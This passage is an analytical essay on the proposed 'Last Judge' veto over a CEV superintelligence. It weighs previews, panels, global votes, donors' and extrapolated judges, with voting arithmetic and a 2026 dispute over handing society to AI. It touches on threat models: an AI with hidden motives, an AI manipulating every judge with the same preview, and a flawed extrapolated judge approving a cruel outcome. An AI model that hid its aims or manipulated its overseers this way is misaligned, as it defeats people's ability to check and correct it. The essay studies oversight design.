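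The oracle presents a forecast. It could include pictures of the future, figures for how many sentient beings exist at different times and how well off they are, and intimate biographies of a few randomly selected, perhaps imaginary, individuals. It could also point out things the reviewer would consider important but hadn't thought to ask about. If the forecast shows a ruined future, the designers can scrap the code and try something else. If even a superintelligence could predict nothing about what the code would do, he thinks people "would be crazy to run it".

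Bostrom also sees drawbacks to a preview, most of which would arise even if the outcome shocked nobody. One attraction of CEV is that opposing groups can each expect to win. A member of the Taliban may believe that everybody would accept his religion after enough honest study, while a Swedish humanist expects the same of her principles. Both can support the procedure as long as neither knows the result. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on rules by which an AI should work it out. They can agree more easily before the AI has an answer, or if it doesn't tell anyone. After a preview, at least one side would know it had lost.

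Something similar could happen to the project's sponsors. Bostrom considers an AI built to do whatever is morally best, and suggests that its sponsors might lose their resolve if they saw all the sacrifices this required. He also thinks people may have reason to want a future with surprises and unplanned growth. If they could reject every outcome that displeased them, the future would be shaped by their current prejudices.

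On balance, Bostrom still considers it prudent for the designers to preview the outcome if they can. He would let the reviewer veto the outcome but not adjust its details, and after a few vetoes the designers would abandon the whole project. Bostrom says the main purpose of ratification is to avoid catastrophic error, since a future that wasted a good deal of what the universe offers could still be wonderful.

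His worry about sponsors seems minor by comparison. Sponsors who find out that they will get less than they hoped may demand a larger share, which would be unfair to everyone else, but humanity would survive it. Nobody who saw a substantial chance that the AI would destroy the world would give up an effective check to avoid that quarrel. It is also not obvious that the designers should want sponsors to pay for something the sponsors would reject if they knew what it was. But these points don't address needless vetoes, which also risk extinction if rivals are close behind.

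The designers could also restore some of the ignorance by having the oracle replace the names of religions, countries and political movements with random labels. The Taliban and the humanist would then learn that one of their views has died out but not which, though a careful reader might guess it from the details. Labels also wouldn't help someone who objects to the content whoever wins, such as the Greeks with their glorious deaths. If only a Last Judge sees the preview, the factions learn nothing beyond the verdict, and the remaining problem is the judge's own loyalties.

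### Whether people must endorse what their improved selves want

How much the judge's reaction should count depends on how much authority an improved version of a person has over the actual person. Bostrom notes that CEV resembles ideal observer theories in ethics, which explain "good" and "right" by the judgments of an all-knowing, clear-headed and impartial observer, although CEV doesn't need any claim about what these words mean. Ideal adviser theories resemble CEV even more closely. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, what is good for a person is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. On this view the judge's distaste counts for little, because the advisers know everything the judge knows and much more.

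Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that if people know that reflection would lead them to pursue some aim, they have a reason to pursue it now. Someone about to drink a liquid without knowing it is poisoned has a reason not to drink it, because they would refuse it if they knew. The example is persuasive partly because the drinker already wants to live and lacks only one fact. An improved self that had stopped caring about survival, or had acquired a passion that the present self cannot understand, would differ from the present self in more than knowledge.

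Connie Rosati, another philosopher, proposed a further condition. Besides the adviser wanting something for a person, the person must, in an ordinary calm and clear-headed state, care what they would want under the conditions that produce the adviser. People could meet this requirement without a preview by accepting CEV as a procedure, because they need to care about those conditions and not about each piece of advice. Still, they might learn from the advice that the procedure isn't the one they thought they had accepted. Joe Carlsmith has pointed out a related difficulty, that different ways of idealizing a person may lead to different advice, which leaves the actual person to choose among them.

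David Sobel raised the more alarming possibility that an ideal adviser would look back on its former self's life as most people would look on a future with severe brain damage, and prefer that its former self die. A reader who commented on the Arbital article suggests limiting the adviser's improvements to knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see its former self as misinformed rather than hopeless. This might well work, but if it didn't, and extrapolated humanity concluded that actual humanity would be better off dead, someone who looked at the outcome before launch could veto it.

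Yudkowsky requires more endorsement in some settings than in others. He thinks people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition over Fred's protests. His reason is that people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering. He thinks an AI calls for different precautions. He can imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he "would want there to be a comprehensible reason".

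That phrase suggests a sensible standard for a judge, who should be able to see why people who started out like us would come to want the outcome, even without liking it or understanding all of it. This also fits Yudkowsky's rule that an incomprehensible "don't" deserves more trust than an incomprehensible "do". An unexplained ban on destroying cheesecakes would do little harm if it were a mistake, but the lack of an explanation should count heavily against approving a plan to remake everybody's life.

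Yudkowsky might object to giving the judge the reasons. He thinks a CEV that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt people, because they should invent their own philosophies and not ask their extrapolated selves for the answers. But this is an objection to publishing the reasoning, and it is much weaker if one judge reads it in a closed room.

### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

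In June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog argued that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. Bentham's Bulldog also argued that a human veto would make these decisions worse, just as letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his chess.

This argument is good once everybody knows that the player is Carlsen, but a Last Judge looks at a system whose aims are still in question. An amateur who can't improve Carlsen's opening can still notice that the person at the board isn't playing chess. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only after strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, and after they have made good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog also doesn't want an early handover to be final, and suggests a legal process by which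 people could take back control. CEV as Yudkowsky describes it can replace itself if extrapolated humanity wants that, but it gives actual people no such process, so there is more reason to look at the outcome before launch.

The essay also contains a proposal that would make it less dangerous to look at the outcome before launch. People might keep the solar system and run it by ordinary values, while the AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. The judge would then see an Earth much as people like it and have less reason to be shocked, though Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best use of distant space might still horrify most people.

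By autumn the subject had reached the press. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reports that Ball told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry largely expects machines to take over running society, because this seems inevitable rather than because people agree that it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who would not choose rule by a benevolent AI but prefers it to everyone dying.

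On 25 November Axios reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers. The article also quotes Alexandr Wang of Meta, who had written after a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a drug (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns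 against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its story, and on 5 December Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover.

Most of these people are arguing about who should have day-to-day control, which a Last Judge would not have. The example of the cars is still relevant to whether anyone should preview the outcome. People can trust a car because it has a record of many journeys, including the ones that went wrong. A CEV that the designers can launch only once has no such record, and a preview, though a poor substitute, is better than no evidence.

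Amodei's reply also gives a reason to look at the outcome that doesn't depend on the judge being wise. According to Castro, he thinks no gain in efficiency or security can justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compares this to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify taking them out of people's hands. On this view, people should have a say in their future even if they are worse at choosing it than the AI, so Carlsen's skill doesn't matter. Yudkowsky could answer that CEV already is self-determination, because it acts on what people would decide. But predicting what people would decide is not the same as letting them decide. Amodei also wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and approval from one person picked by the designers would not be such a process.

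## Which person or group should judge

A judge picked by the designers answers only to them, which is a reason to consider other candidates. The 2004 essay mentions two possibilities: a single broad-minded individual and a vote of the programming team. The designers could also appoint a panel or let all of humanity decide.

### A judge who is hard to shock

Yudkowsky asks for only two qualities in a Last Judge, tolerance and broad-mindedness. He doesn't mention intelligence, technical knowledge or kindness. A more tolerant judge will raise fewer false alarms but miss more disasters, possibly many more. Suppose, for illustration, that each preview has a shock score, and that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for good futures and 2 for disasters. A judge who cancels everything above 1 will cancel 16 percent of good futures and miss 16 percent of disasters.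 A more tolerant judge who cancels only above 2 will cancel 2 percent of good futures but miss half of all disasters.

Tolerance changes only how much shock the judge will put up with. To reduce both kinds of error, the judge has to be better at telling disasters from good futures. If disasters averaged 3 on a more discerning judge's scale, that judge could cancel everything above 1.5 and would wrongly cancel only 7 percent of good futures and allow only 7 percent of disasters.

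Identifying who has this ability is harder. Someone who has changed their mind about a serious moral question, and can still explain why, has some practice. The judge should also be able to refuse people who have spent years on the project, but should not object out of habit. Yudkowsky admits that if he disagreed with a running CEV, he might just be "an ornery guy who would find fault" with anything it did.

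The designers could test candidates on invented previews, some of them disguised disasters, and count the mistakes. But somebody would have to decide which of the invented futures were good, and candidates who agreed with the designers would score best. Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem with Samantha Atkins, a correspondent who suggests that a few rare people may have a better vision of the future than everyone else. He replies that designers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into a search for leaders would be "taking over the world by proxy". Tolerance is also a criterion that the designers chose. This objection applies less to a judge, who leads nobody and can't shape the outcome, but a team that screens for the right sort of person will probably choose someone much like its members.

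### Whether a veto is a larger vote

Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. But a Last Judge has a power that nobody else has. He would presumably reply that a refusal is not a vote, since everyone has the right to decline to take part in something.

This is convincing for an engineer who resigns, because the engineer withdraws only their own labor and the others can carry on. A judge who says no stops everyone else, including people who badly wanted the future in the preview. If the judge didn't work on the AI, they have no labor to withdraw and are using a right that belongs to the designers. So a judge who can only refuse can't be accused of taking over the world, but still has a power that other people lack.

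Whether the veto is unfair depends on how the judge may use it. A referee has powers that no player has, and the players accept this because the referee doesn't play and may not favor a side. A judge who asks only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow is in a similar position, except that the judge will have to live with the outcome.

The essay also contains a way to keep favoritism out of the appointment. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky won't listen to Dennis, and he treats everyone else the same way by deleting an adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. With the name deleted, "Make me the judge" no longer recommends anyone. A proposal to hold a lottery among qualified volunteers would be unaffected, but the designers would still have to decide who is qualified.

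### Advice for al-Qaeda

When people asked what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, Yudkowsky answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He expected any careless team to fail in a similar way. To make the question interesting, he imagined extraordinary terrorists who had solved the technical problems and still held all of al-Qaeda's moral views, but were afraid of ruining the future through a mistake they couldn't see. He refused to write a bill of rights into the AI because he was following the advice he would give them.

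Any advice to the terrorists has to be advice they would take. In Yudkowsky's essay, the terrorists consider what they would advise an atheistic American Jew who is building a superintelligence. One suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and implement what he finds. Another replies that he would never do it, and that they need advice general enough to rescue someone from errors he doesn't know he is making. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to rely on an improved version of himself and, in case he is too mistaken even for that to work, to include the whole world in the extrapolation. They would prefer that he include only Muslims, but they can't expect him to agree. The American would give the terrorists the same advice, so both sides arrive at CEV.

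The essay's own description of the judge does poorly on this test. Terrorists told to appoint someone tolerant and broad-minded would choose someone tolerant by al-Qaeda's standards. They would expect Yudkowsky to choose a secular friend, and neither side would trust the other's judge. More useful advice would be to choose someone outside one's own movement, preferably someone one's enemies would also accept.

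Yudkowsky advises the terrorists to surround a Last Judge with many safeguards, so that they keep imagining "Islam triumphant" and never glimpse a future of atheists that would tempt them to meddle. The same test applies to a judge from his own circle. If extrapolated humanity turned out to be devoutly Muslim, that judge might easily mistake this for a disaster, and the terrorists would want safeguards against the judge.

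The designers could hide the future's religion from the judge in both cases, but this would also hide whether anybody had imposed it by force. It seems safer to show it and choose a judge who could approve a future in which their own side had lost, such as a devout Muslim who could accept a world of atheists or an atheist who could accept a world of Muslims.

Designers who really are wiser than al-Qaeda give up their advantage if they follow only advice that al-Qaeda could also use. But the terrorists are just as sure of their own wisdom, and this test is meant for people who can't tell from their own certainty who is right. A more serious limitation is that the test doesn't identify a single judge, since a stranger chosen by lot, a panel of opponents and a vote of all humanity could each pass.

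### The designers

A vote of the programming team does badly on this test, because the voters all come from one movement. But the programmers know the code and its likely faults, so they may recognize that an odd feature of the preview is a bug rather than a moral discovery. They can also stop the work on their own authority.

However, the programmers have spent years on the project and want it to succeed. If they built the extrapolation wrongly because they misunderstood human wishes, the same misunderstanding may make the result look natural to them. They would also know why they had voted no, whereas a separate judge would give them only a single digit. If they read the preview and disliked ten features, they could rewrite the code until all ten were gone. That could amount to 10 bits of influence in one revision, so the limit of three tries would hardly restrain them.

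They would be more useful as the judge's teachers. They could explain what a faulty extrapolation might look like, then leave before anyone opened the preview.

### A panel of three

Several judges can correct one another if they make different mistakes. Suppose there are three, and that each independently approves one disaster in ten and cancels one good outcome in ten. If any one of them can cancel, a disaster gets through only when all three miss it, with probability

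0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

But a good outcome now needs three approvals, so the false alarm rate is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271, or 27.1 percent.

Under majority rule the panel goes wrong when at least two judges do, which has the same probability for both kinds of error:

3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

| Rule | Missed disasters | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
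| One judge | 10% | 10% |
| Any of three can cancel | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must cancel | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A majority of three judges is better than a single judge on both counts. It is also better than letting any one of the three cancel, unless the disasters are far worse than extinction. Suppose, as before, that half of all designs are faulty and that a veto leaves a 20 percent chance of a good future. If every fault means extinction, the chance of a good future is 55 percent with one judge, 59 percent with a majority, and 49 percent if any of the three can cancel. With no judge, it is 50 percent. If a fault instead brings a future worth −9, where a good one is worth 1, the expected value is 0.46 under majority rule and 0.49 if any judge can cancel.

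Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If several well-meaning agents can each start a project on their own judgment, somebody will start it more often than is best. Armstrong (2016) applies this to geoengineering, which the most optimistic country might begin even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea. He adds that the reverse holds when any one of many people can block a project, so each of them should raise their estimate of its benefits.

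Suppose a judge initially considers disaster and a good outcome equally likely, and that previews alarm a judge 90 percent of the time if the outcome is a disaster and 10 percent of the time if it is good. A judge working alone who is alarmed should raise the probability of disaster to 90 percent. But on a panel of three where anyone can cancel, a judge's veto changes the result only if the other two approve. If the judges' reactions are independent, the probability that this judge is alarmed and the other two are not is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 for a disaster and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for a good outcome. When the veto changes the result, the probability of disaster is therefore only 10 percent.

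Telling the judges this would still be dangerous. If all three were alarmed, and each assumed that the other two had approved, nobody would cancel. The designers would do better to allow for the effect when they choose the voting rule, and have each judge vote on their own view of the preview.

All of these figures assume that the judges' errors are independent, which they would not be on a real panel. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that votes are independent in the required sense only if the truth is the only thing that influences all of them. In many expert panels, and arguably in every courtroom, the members all respond to the same evidence, as the judges would to the preview.

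Suppose each judge misses 10 percent of disasters, and half of those are ones the preview doesn't reveal. Every judge will miss that half, so 5 percent of disasters will get through however many judges there are. With three judges, the total is 5.0 percent if any one of them can cancel and 5.8 percent under majority rule. Letting any judge cancel therefore misses fifty times as many disasters as the 0.1 percent it would miss if the judges' errors were all independent.

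Judges from different countries and religions are less likely to share the blind spots of one upbringing, but their diversity doesn't help if something is missing from the preview, and it doesn't help much if the AI can manipulate all of them with the same material. Judges who discuss the preview with one another would probably understand it better but also tend to make the same mistakes. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes this fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. A reasonable compromise would be for each judge to record a provisional verdict before the discussion.

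### All of humanity

The people who will live under the AI have the best claim to approve it, and a vote of everyone would come closest to the democratic legitimacy that Amodei asks for. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet also supports a large electorate. If voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as their number grows. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, some later theorems support a small group or imply that even very large groups remain fallible.

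Condorcet's result also means that adding voters makes a majority less reliable if the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a good future shocks people so much that each has a 55 percent chance of rejecting it, a majority of 1,001 independent voters will approve it less than one time in a thousand. With billions of voters, it would have almost no chance. A unanimity rule would fail even if only one person in a million objected, because there would still be about eight thousand vetoes.

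Yudkowsky had little faith in this kind of vote. In a May 2003 exchange with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, he wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He thought that democracy gives people an illusion of infallibility, and that Congress is dangerous because it can't understand how little it knows. In the CEV essay he objects to direct voting because people's decisions don't yet match what they would want on reflection, though he expects it to become a good method once people have grown wiser. The same objection applies to a Last Judge, who is also a person making an unextrapolated decision. If it rules out humanity as a judge, the designers need a reason to think their chosen individual is better.

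A vote of humanity would also exclude some people whom CEV includes. The Arbital article proposes that the extrapolation cover very young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, none of whom could vote on a preview. Many others would not vote, and somebody would have to decide how to interpret their silence. In his 2004 announcement, Yudkowsky joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, the arrival of superintelligence, he would assume the entire human species was okay with his plan.

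Goertzel proposed that humanity study successive extrapolations until they agree, so that people would at least be better informed when they decided. If the first extrapolation were correct, the later ones would repeat it, but he expected the machine to depend on many approximations, so the early results would probably differ. He liked that living people would take part in deciding their own fate instead of leaving it to a computation.

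Agreement between rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because the results may change the people being studied. Suppose 40 percent of extrapolated humanity would want everyone to move their minds into computers, but the first extrapolation wrongly reports 70 percent. If enough people defer to that result, the true figure may rise to 70 percent, and an accurate second extrapolation will seem to confirm the first. Yudkowsky feared that people who consult their extrapolated selves might one day discover that they knew no other way to find an answer.

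In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Goertzel describes experiments with a reasoning program that repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The program sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from the original set, even though a consistent set was close by. Repeated extrapolation is a different process, but it too could settle on something remote from what people wanted at the start, which is another reason for caution.

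Goertzel came to prefer dropping most of the extrapolation. In his version of the story of Fred and Steve, Fred wants to marry Susie, and the AI concludes that an improved Fred would be disgusted by the idea. Goertzel thinks most people would be wary of a machine that then acted on the improved Fred's opinion. His alternative is to find a set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, supported by evidence and close on average to what people actually hold, and to update it as people change. Less would then depend on a single judgment at launch, but he expects such a system to inherit more of humanity's bad qualities. People could also disagree about how much weight each criterion should have, and somebody would still have to approve the weights.

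### If a government takes over the project

The designers may not get to choose the judge. In his 2005 critique, Hibbard predicted that if Yudkowsky's institute were the first to develop true AI, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicized their work. He cited as a precedent the case of George Davida, a professor of electrical engineering in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government suppressed Davida's work because it threatened the government's ability to break foreign codes.

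Hibbard adds that the government has since more or less given up trying to suppress cryptography, after a flood of publications. This weakens the precedent, but it doesn't help a Last Judge much, because publishing the design of a superintelligence would give it to every careless rival. The government also has a stronger motive with AI, because it would want to use the AI and not just keep it from others.

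Officials who took over the project could keep the judge, appoint their own or do without one. Even if they kept the judge, an official who could replace judges until one approved the outcome would in practice control the veto. The designers' search for a tolerant person would then have been wasted, since a government would probably care more about loyalty.

Hibbard also describes a milder possibility, in which the government first invites the group to cooperate, provided its members can get security clearances. The judge would presumably need one too. This would limit the choice to people one government trusts, whereas under the al-Qaeda test the judge should be someone the other side would trust as well.

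More broadly, Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that the people who work out how to give an AI a goal may not be the ones who make the critical decisions. Reckless people convinced they had found the objectively correct goal might remove the check, and they could dismiss a living judge even more easily than an extrapolated one.

If a panel had members from rival states and any member could cancel the launch, no government could approve it alone, provided the others had some physical control over the machine. But each government could then threaten a veto unless the designers changed the AI's goal in its favor. To prevent this, the panel's members would have to be independent of the governments that sent them, which is hard to arrange when those governments care so much about the decision.

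## Giving the veto to an extrapolated mind

Nobody can threaten, bribe or kidnap a judge who exists only as a prediction. An extrapolated judge should also be harder to shock than a living one, because it would understand why people in the predicted future live as they do. Yudkowsky seems to call for such a judge when he says designers should never act without giving "some humane higher intelligence a veto", because they aren't smart enough to do without one. But his later designs for an extrapolated judge respond to a more specific fear, that most people would tolerate cruelty to others even after extrapolation.

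### A selfish majority

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky supposes that only 20 percent of people are nice, or would become nice if the AI extrapolated them. He thinks this might be enough to account for all the famous acts of kindness. The other 80 percent would not vote for everlasting hell, because they would have to live in it. But they would have no selfish reason to oppose the rule allowing people to torture beings on their own computers, because no voter would be among the victims. Only those who care about fairness would mind. The majority might also rewrite the procedure to exclude everyone else, or make sure the nice 20 percent grew up selfish too.

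He thought this unlikely, but he called his own reasoning worthless because it rested on intuition. He took some comfort in the thought that anyone who calls humanity rotten must be comparing it with something better, which a human mind also imagined. He also expected kind wishes to reinforce one another and hateful ones to cancel out. His examples were Belfast's Catholics and Protestants, whose wishes conflict because they hate each other, and Gandhi and Martin Luther King, whose wishes add up because both love everybody.

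This doesn't help with the torture rule, because the majority in that case need not hate anyone. They are all indifferent to the same victims, who don't exist yet, so the extrapolation includes no victims' wishes to weigh against the majority's.

The Arbital article calls this the "selfish bastards" problem and raises the majority to 90 percent. These people would happily legalize owning artificial people as slaves, provided they were among the owners. CEV normally gives some protection to a minority that cares strongly. For example, Yudkowsky expects that a small number of animal-rights activists could prevent cruelty to animals, since few people would gain much from it once a superintelligence could provide for them. But here he stipulates that the majority enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that they outweigh even a strong objection. If the AI added up the strength of people's wishes,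 each opponent would have to care more than nine times as much as each supporter to prevent this, or more than four times as much with the essay's 80 and 20 percent.

In such a case, the people building the AI would lose their usual reasons for sharing control. Being fair to the majority would mean being unfair to the artificial people. The builders would not betray any supporters by keeping control, because the majority is assumed neither to have supported the project nor to have been able to block it. They would also have no reason to defer to a wiser process, because the result would still be wrong by the standards of their own extrapolated selves.

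People still disagree about how likely this is. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an online essay from the spring of 2026, argues that even a dictator's extrapolated wishes would probably produce a good future. Much of what dictators do comes from having to buy off cronies and crush rivals, and a dictator with nothing to fear could stop doing it. Someone who only wants a thing from other minds also wouldn't need to make them suffer. The ideal way to produce meat is an industrial process that feels nothing, and the same reasoning suggests that Arbital's slaveowners could have machines without feelings do their work. The essay puts the probability that things would turn out fine in Putin's case above 90 percent.

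Several commenters reply that some people want the suffering itself. A religious zealot might stop believing in God and still want a hell, because hell had become his idea of justice. One commenter considers a superintelligence in Putin's hands worse than extinction. The author answers that people would rarely keep such wishes after reflection, and that those who did would rarely want more suffering just because they had more resources. Someone who hates Bob might torture Bob forever, but would have to hold very unusual views to create trillions of copies of him to torture.

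Even if the author is right, a judge may still have many objections. The essay compares a dictator's future with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, and a wonderful galaxy in which one person, Bob, is tortured would be better than either. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has yet reflected in the way that extrapolation requires. The author suggests a survey on whether people would want to keep false beliefs, but the respondents would not have done that reflection.

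### The donors' veto

In 2010 a commenter told Yudkowsky that running CEV on all of humanity was scary, and that they had no good reason to expect that they or the people they cared about would survive. Yudkowsky replied that his colleague Michael Vassar usually raised this concern within the institute. He added that, besides a Last Judge, he had been looking favorably on another check, which was to extrapolate and combine the wishes of the institute's donors and give the result a veto over the whole process but no control over details. He would weight the donors by the share of their income they gave, or by some other measure of effort.

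Under this rule, someone who earns $20,000 a year and gives $2,000 counts for ten times as much as someone who earns $10 million and gives $100,000. A reader objected that donors could increase their weight by earning less, since a gift of $5,000 is 10 percent of a $50,000 salary but 20 percent of a $25,000 one. Another replied that this would make sense only for people whose jobs offered valuable perks in place of pay.

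One commenter joked that donors would be getting the inside track on the Singularity. Yudkowsky answered, "It gets to possibly say 'No', once. Nothing else." This is a good answer to the charge that donors could buy favors, because a donor can't get a private planet by voting no. But it doesn't explain why only donors should have the veto. Yudkowsky would hardly be reassured if al-Qaeda built an AI and gave the veto to its own donors.

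He could reply that those donors would be much wiser after extrapolation. But if extrapolation made even al-Qaeda's donors decent, it would presumably do the same for everyone else, and nobody would need to protect the future from a selfish majority. The veto is useful against such a majority only if people remain very different after extrapolation, and in that case it matters a great deal whose wishes the AI consults.

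### Two votes and a fallback

The Arbital article turns the donors' veto into a procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth, as though nobody were going to check the result.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors alone and lets them vote yes or no on everyone's CEV. If they vote yes, the AI runs it unchanged.
3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but drops the parts of people that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power.
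4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes vote on this fallback CEV. If they vote yes, the AI runs it.
5. If they vote no again, the AI shuts down safely, and the designers rethink the project or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

The contributors can therefore say no twice, compared with once in the 2010 version. The procedure can end in three ways, so their votes have at most as much influence as the designers get from three tries in the 2004 essay. Contributors count in proportion to their contribution, which Yudkowsky suggests measuring by some mix of what they accomplished, what they could reasonably expect to accomplish, and how much they did of what they could have done.

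He proposes this as a way to deal with selfish bastards without taking over the world or exposing anyone to the temptation of seeing the result. The drawback is that nobody alive sees the outcome or agrees to it.

When the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, it deletes any worry a predicted person has about being checked and continues as though the person had never had it, because a veto can influence people who expect it. A president who never vetoes a bill may still shape the law, because legislators don't bother to pass what the president would reject. If extrapolated people adapted their wishes to the contributors' tastes in this way, the contributors would have some control over the details of the future without ever voting no.

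Yudkowsky refers here to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, counting the policy's effects on anyone who predicts the agent. Agents who reason this way could respond to a check even though they exist only in a prediction. The deletion also addresses a problem he had acknowledged in 2010: an extrapolation might aim for an outcome that only just avoids the veto. The AI makes the same deletion when it computes the fallback.

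CEV should show what people would want if they knew more, but here the AI keeps a relevant fact from them. The AI may also find it hard to tell a worry about being checked from ordinary decency. A tyrant and a good neighbor might both ask whether other people would put up with something, the tyrant for tactical reasons and the neighbor for moral ones. If the AI deletes too much, everyone's CEV will look more selfish than it should, and the contributors may veto the wishes of people who would have behaved well.

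### Dropping the selfish parts

Yudkowsky defends the fallback as poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, demands that the contributors be altruistic enough to include the part of her that would act against them if it could. They can reply that they tried including it first, and that she has no grounds for complaint, since that part of her sees nothing wrong with acting unilaterally. He defends the final shutdown similarly, arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built, because "our own power may not be used against us".

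The AI drops parts of people, so most of the selfish majority would keep some influence. Suppose that 90 percent of humanity are selfish, and that the AI discards four fifths of each selfish person's weight but keeps the nice 10 percent whole. The selfish people would retain 18 percent of the original total, and the nice minority's share would rise from 10 percent to 10/28, or about 36 percent. The AI might still get a selfish result, but the minority would need to care only about 1.8 times as much to prevent it, instead of nine times, even if the remaining parts of the majority still favored slavery.

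This is a considerable change from 2004, when Yudkowsky strongly disliked the idea of giving wiser and kinder people more weight because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". The fallback excludes people's wishes by a criterion its designers chose, but only after trying everyone's unfiltered wishes, and the criterion is much narrower than wisdom or kindness.

The criterion may also be too narrow. The AI might reasonably classify a man as concerned about others if, as emperor, he would look after every living human but wouldn't care whether artificial people were in pain. If most of the majority were like him, the fallback would permit slavery too, which is why the contributors need a second vote. It is also unclear how the criterion treats a benevolent despot, who would look after people but never ask what they want. He stays in under Arbital's summary, because he has some concern for others.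 The longer description could exclude him, since it mentions people who would not bother to extrapolate anyone else's wishes.

### Whether contributors deserve the veto

All of this assumes that the contributors belong to the decent minority, as the Arbital example stipulates. If they were instead a random sample of a few thousand people from a population that was 90 percent selfish, their extrapolated wishes would almost certainly favor slavery too, and they would approve it.

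Contributors are not a random sample. Someone who gives a tenth of a modest income to a project meant to benefit everyone has shown some evidence of caring about strangers. This is a good argument for weighting people by effort rather than by the size of their gifts. But people also contribute for profit or power, and someone who hopes to become a God-Emperor has a strong reason to contribute generously.

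A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that the AI should start from equal weights. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for every living person, while Bob wants to include every creature the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weights based on people's current influence. Dennis would include all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. Yudkowsky considers the people now alive a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiation because it stands out. The commenter thinks none of these options stands out enough to end the argument.

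The commenter also points out that equal weights may not produce the cooperation Yudkowsky wants. Almost every researcher, investor and regulator would lose most of their present influence, so they would have a reason to break away. If the goal is to avoid conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence to make breaking away pointless. A much richer future would satisfy people who only want a happy, normal life, but not people who care about what happens in the rest of the world, since their aims compete for the same resources.

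The person who replied doubted that this commenter would be satisfied, but pointed to two new passages, on selfish bastards and on why to include everyone. The contributors' veto answers part of the complaint. With it, an investor can count on the AI not to carry out something the investor's extrapolated self finds horrible, which is a reason to stay in the project. But the investor gets no extra say among acceptable futures, so someone who already has great influence may still prefer to build their own AI. The people with the most power to disrupt the project also may not be contributors. A hostile regulator, for example, would get one ordinary vote and no share of the veto.

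### An improved Steve who isn't Steve

These difficulties would remain even if extrapolation worked perfectly, and Cederborg also considers what happens if it doesn't. A vast number of rules could turn a given human being into some other mind, and he argues that none of them is objectively correct. For example, someone might want to keep the family farm as it always was, and then learn that every generation changed it completely. An improved version of this person might want to preserve the farm as it is now or to keep changing it, and the AI couldn't work out which version is the real one, however intelligent it was.

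In his main example, the designers want to extrapolate a man named Steve (not the Steve whom Fred hates) and give the improved Steve a veto. Their procedure relies on an unexamined and wrong assumption about what a human mind is, so it starts from something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but differs from Steve in an important way. The procedure makes this thing intelligent enough to understand everything, including that it did not begin as a human being. The thing is very uncomfortable interfering in any process that humans have started. It dislikes what the AI is going to do, but it dislikes using the veto even more, so it approves.

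The extrapolated mind could approve the flawed version of CEV that Cederborg criticized earlier, in which a few hateful fanatics gain control. The AI might then use enormous resources to hurt Steve, with the consent of a judge that the designers derived from him.

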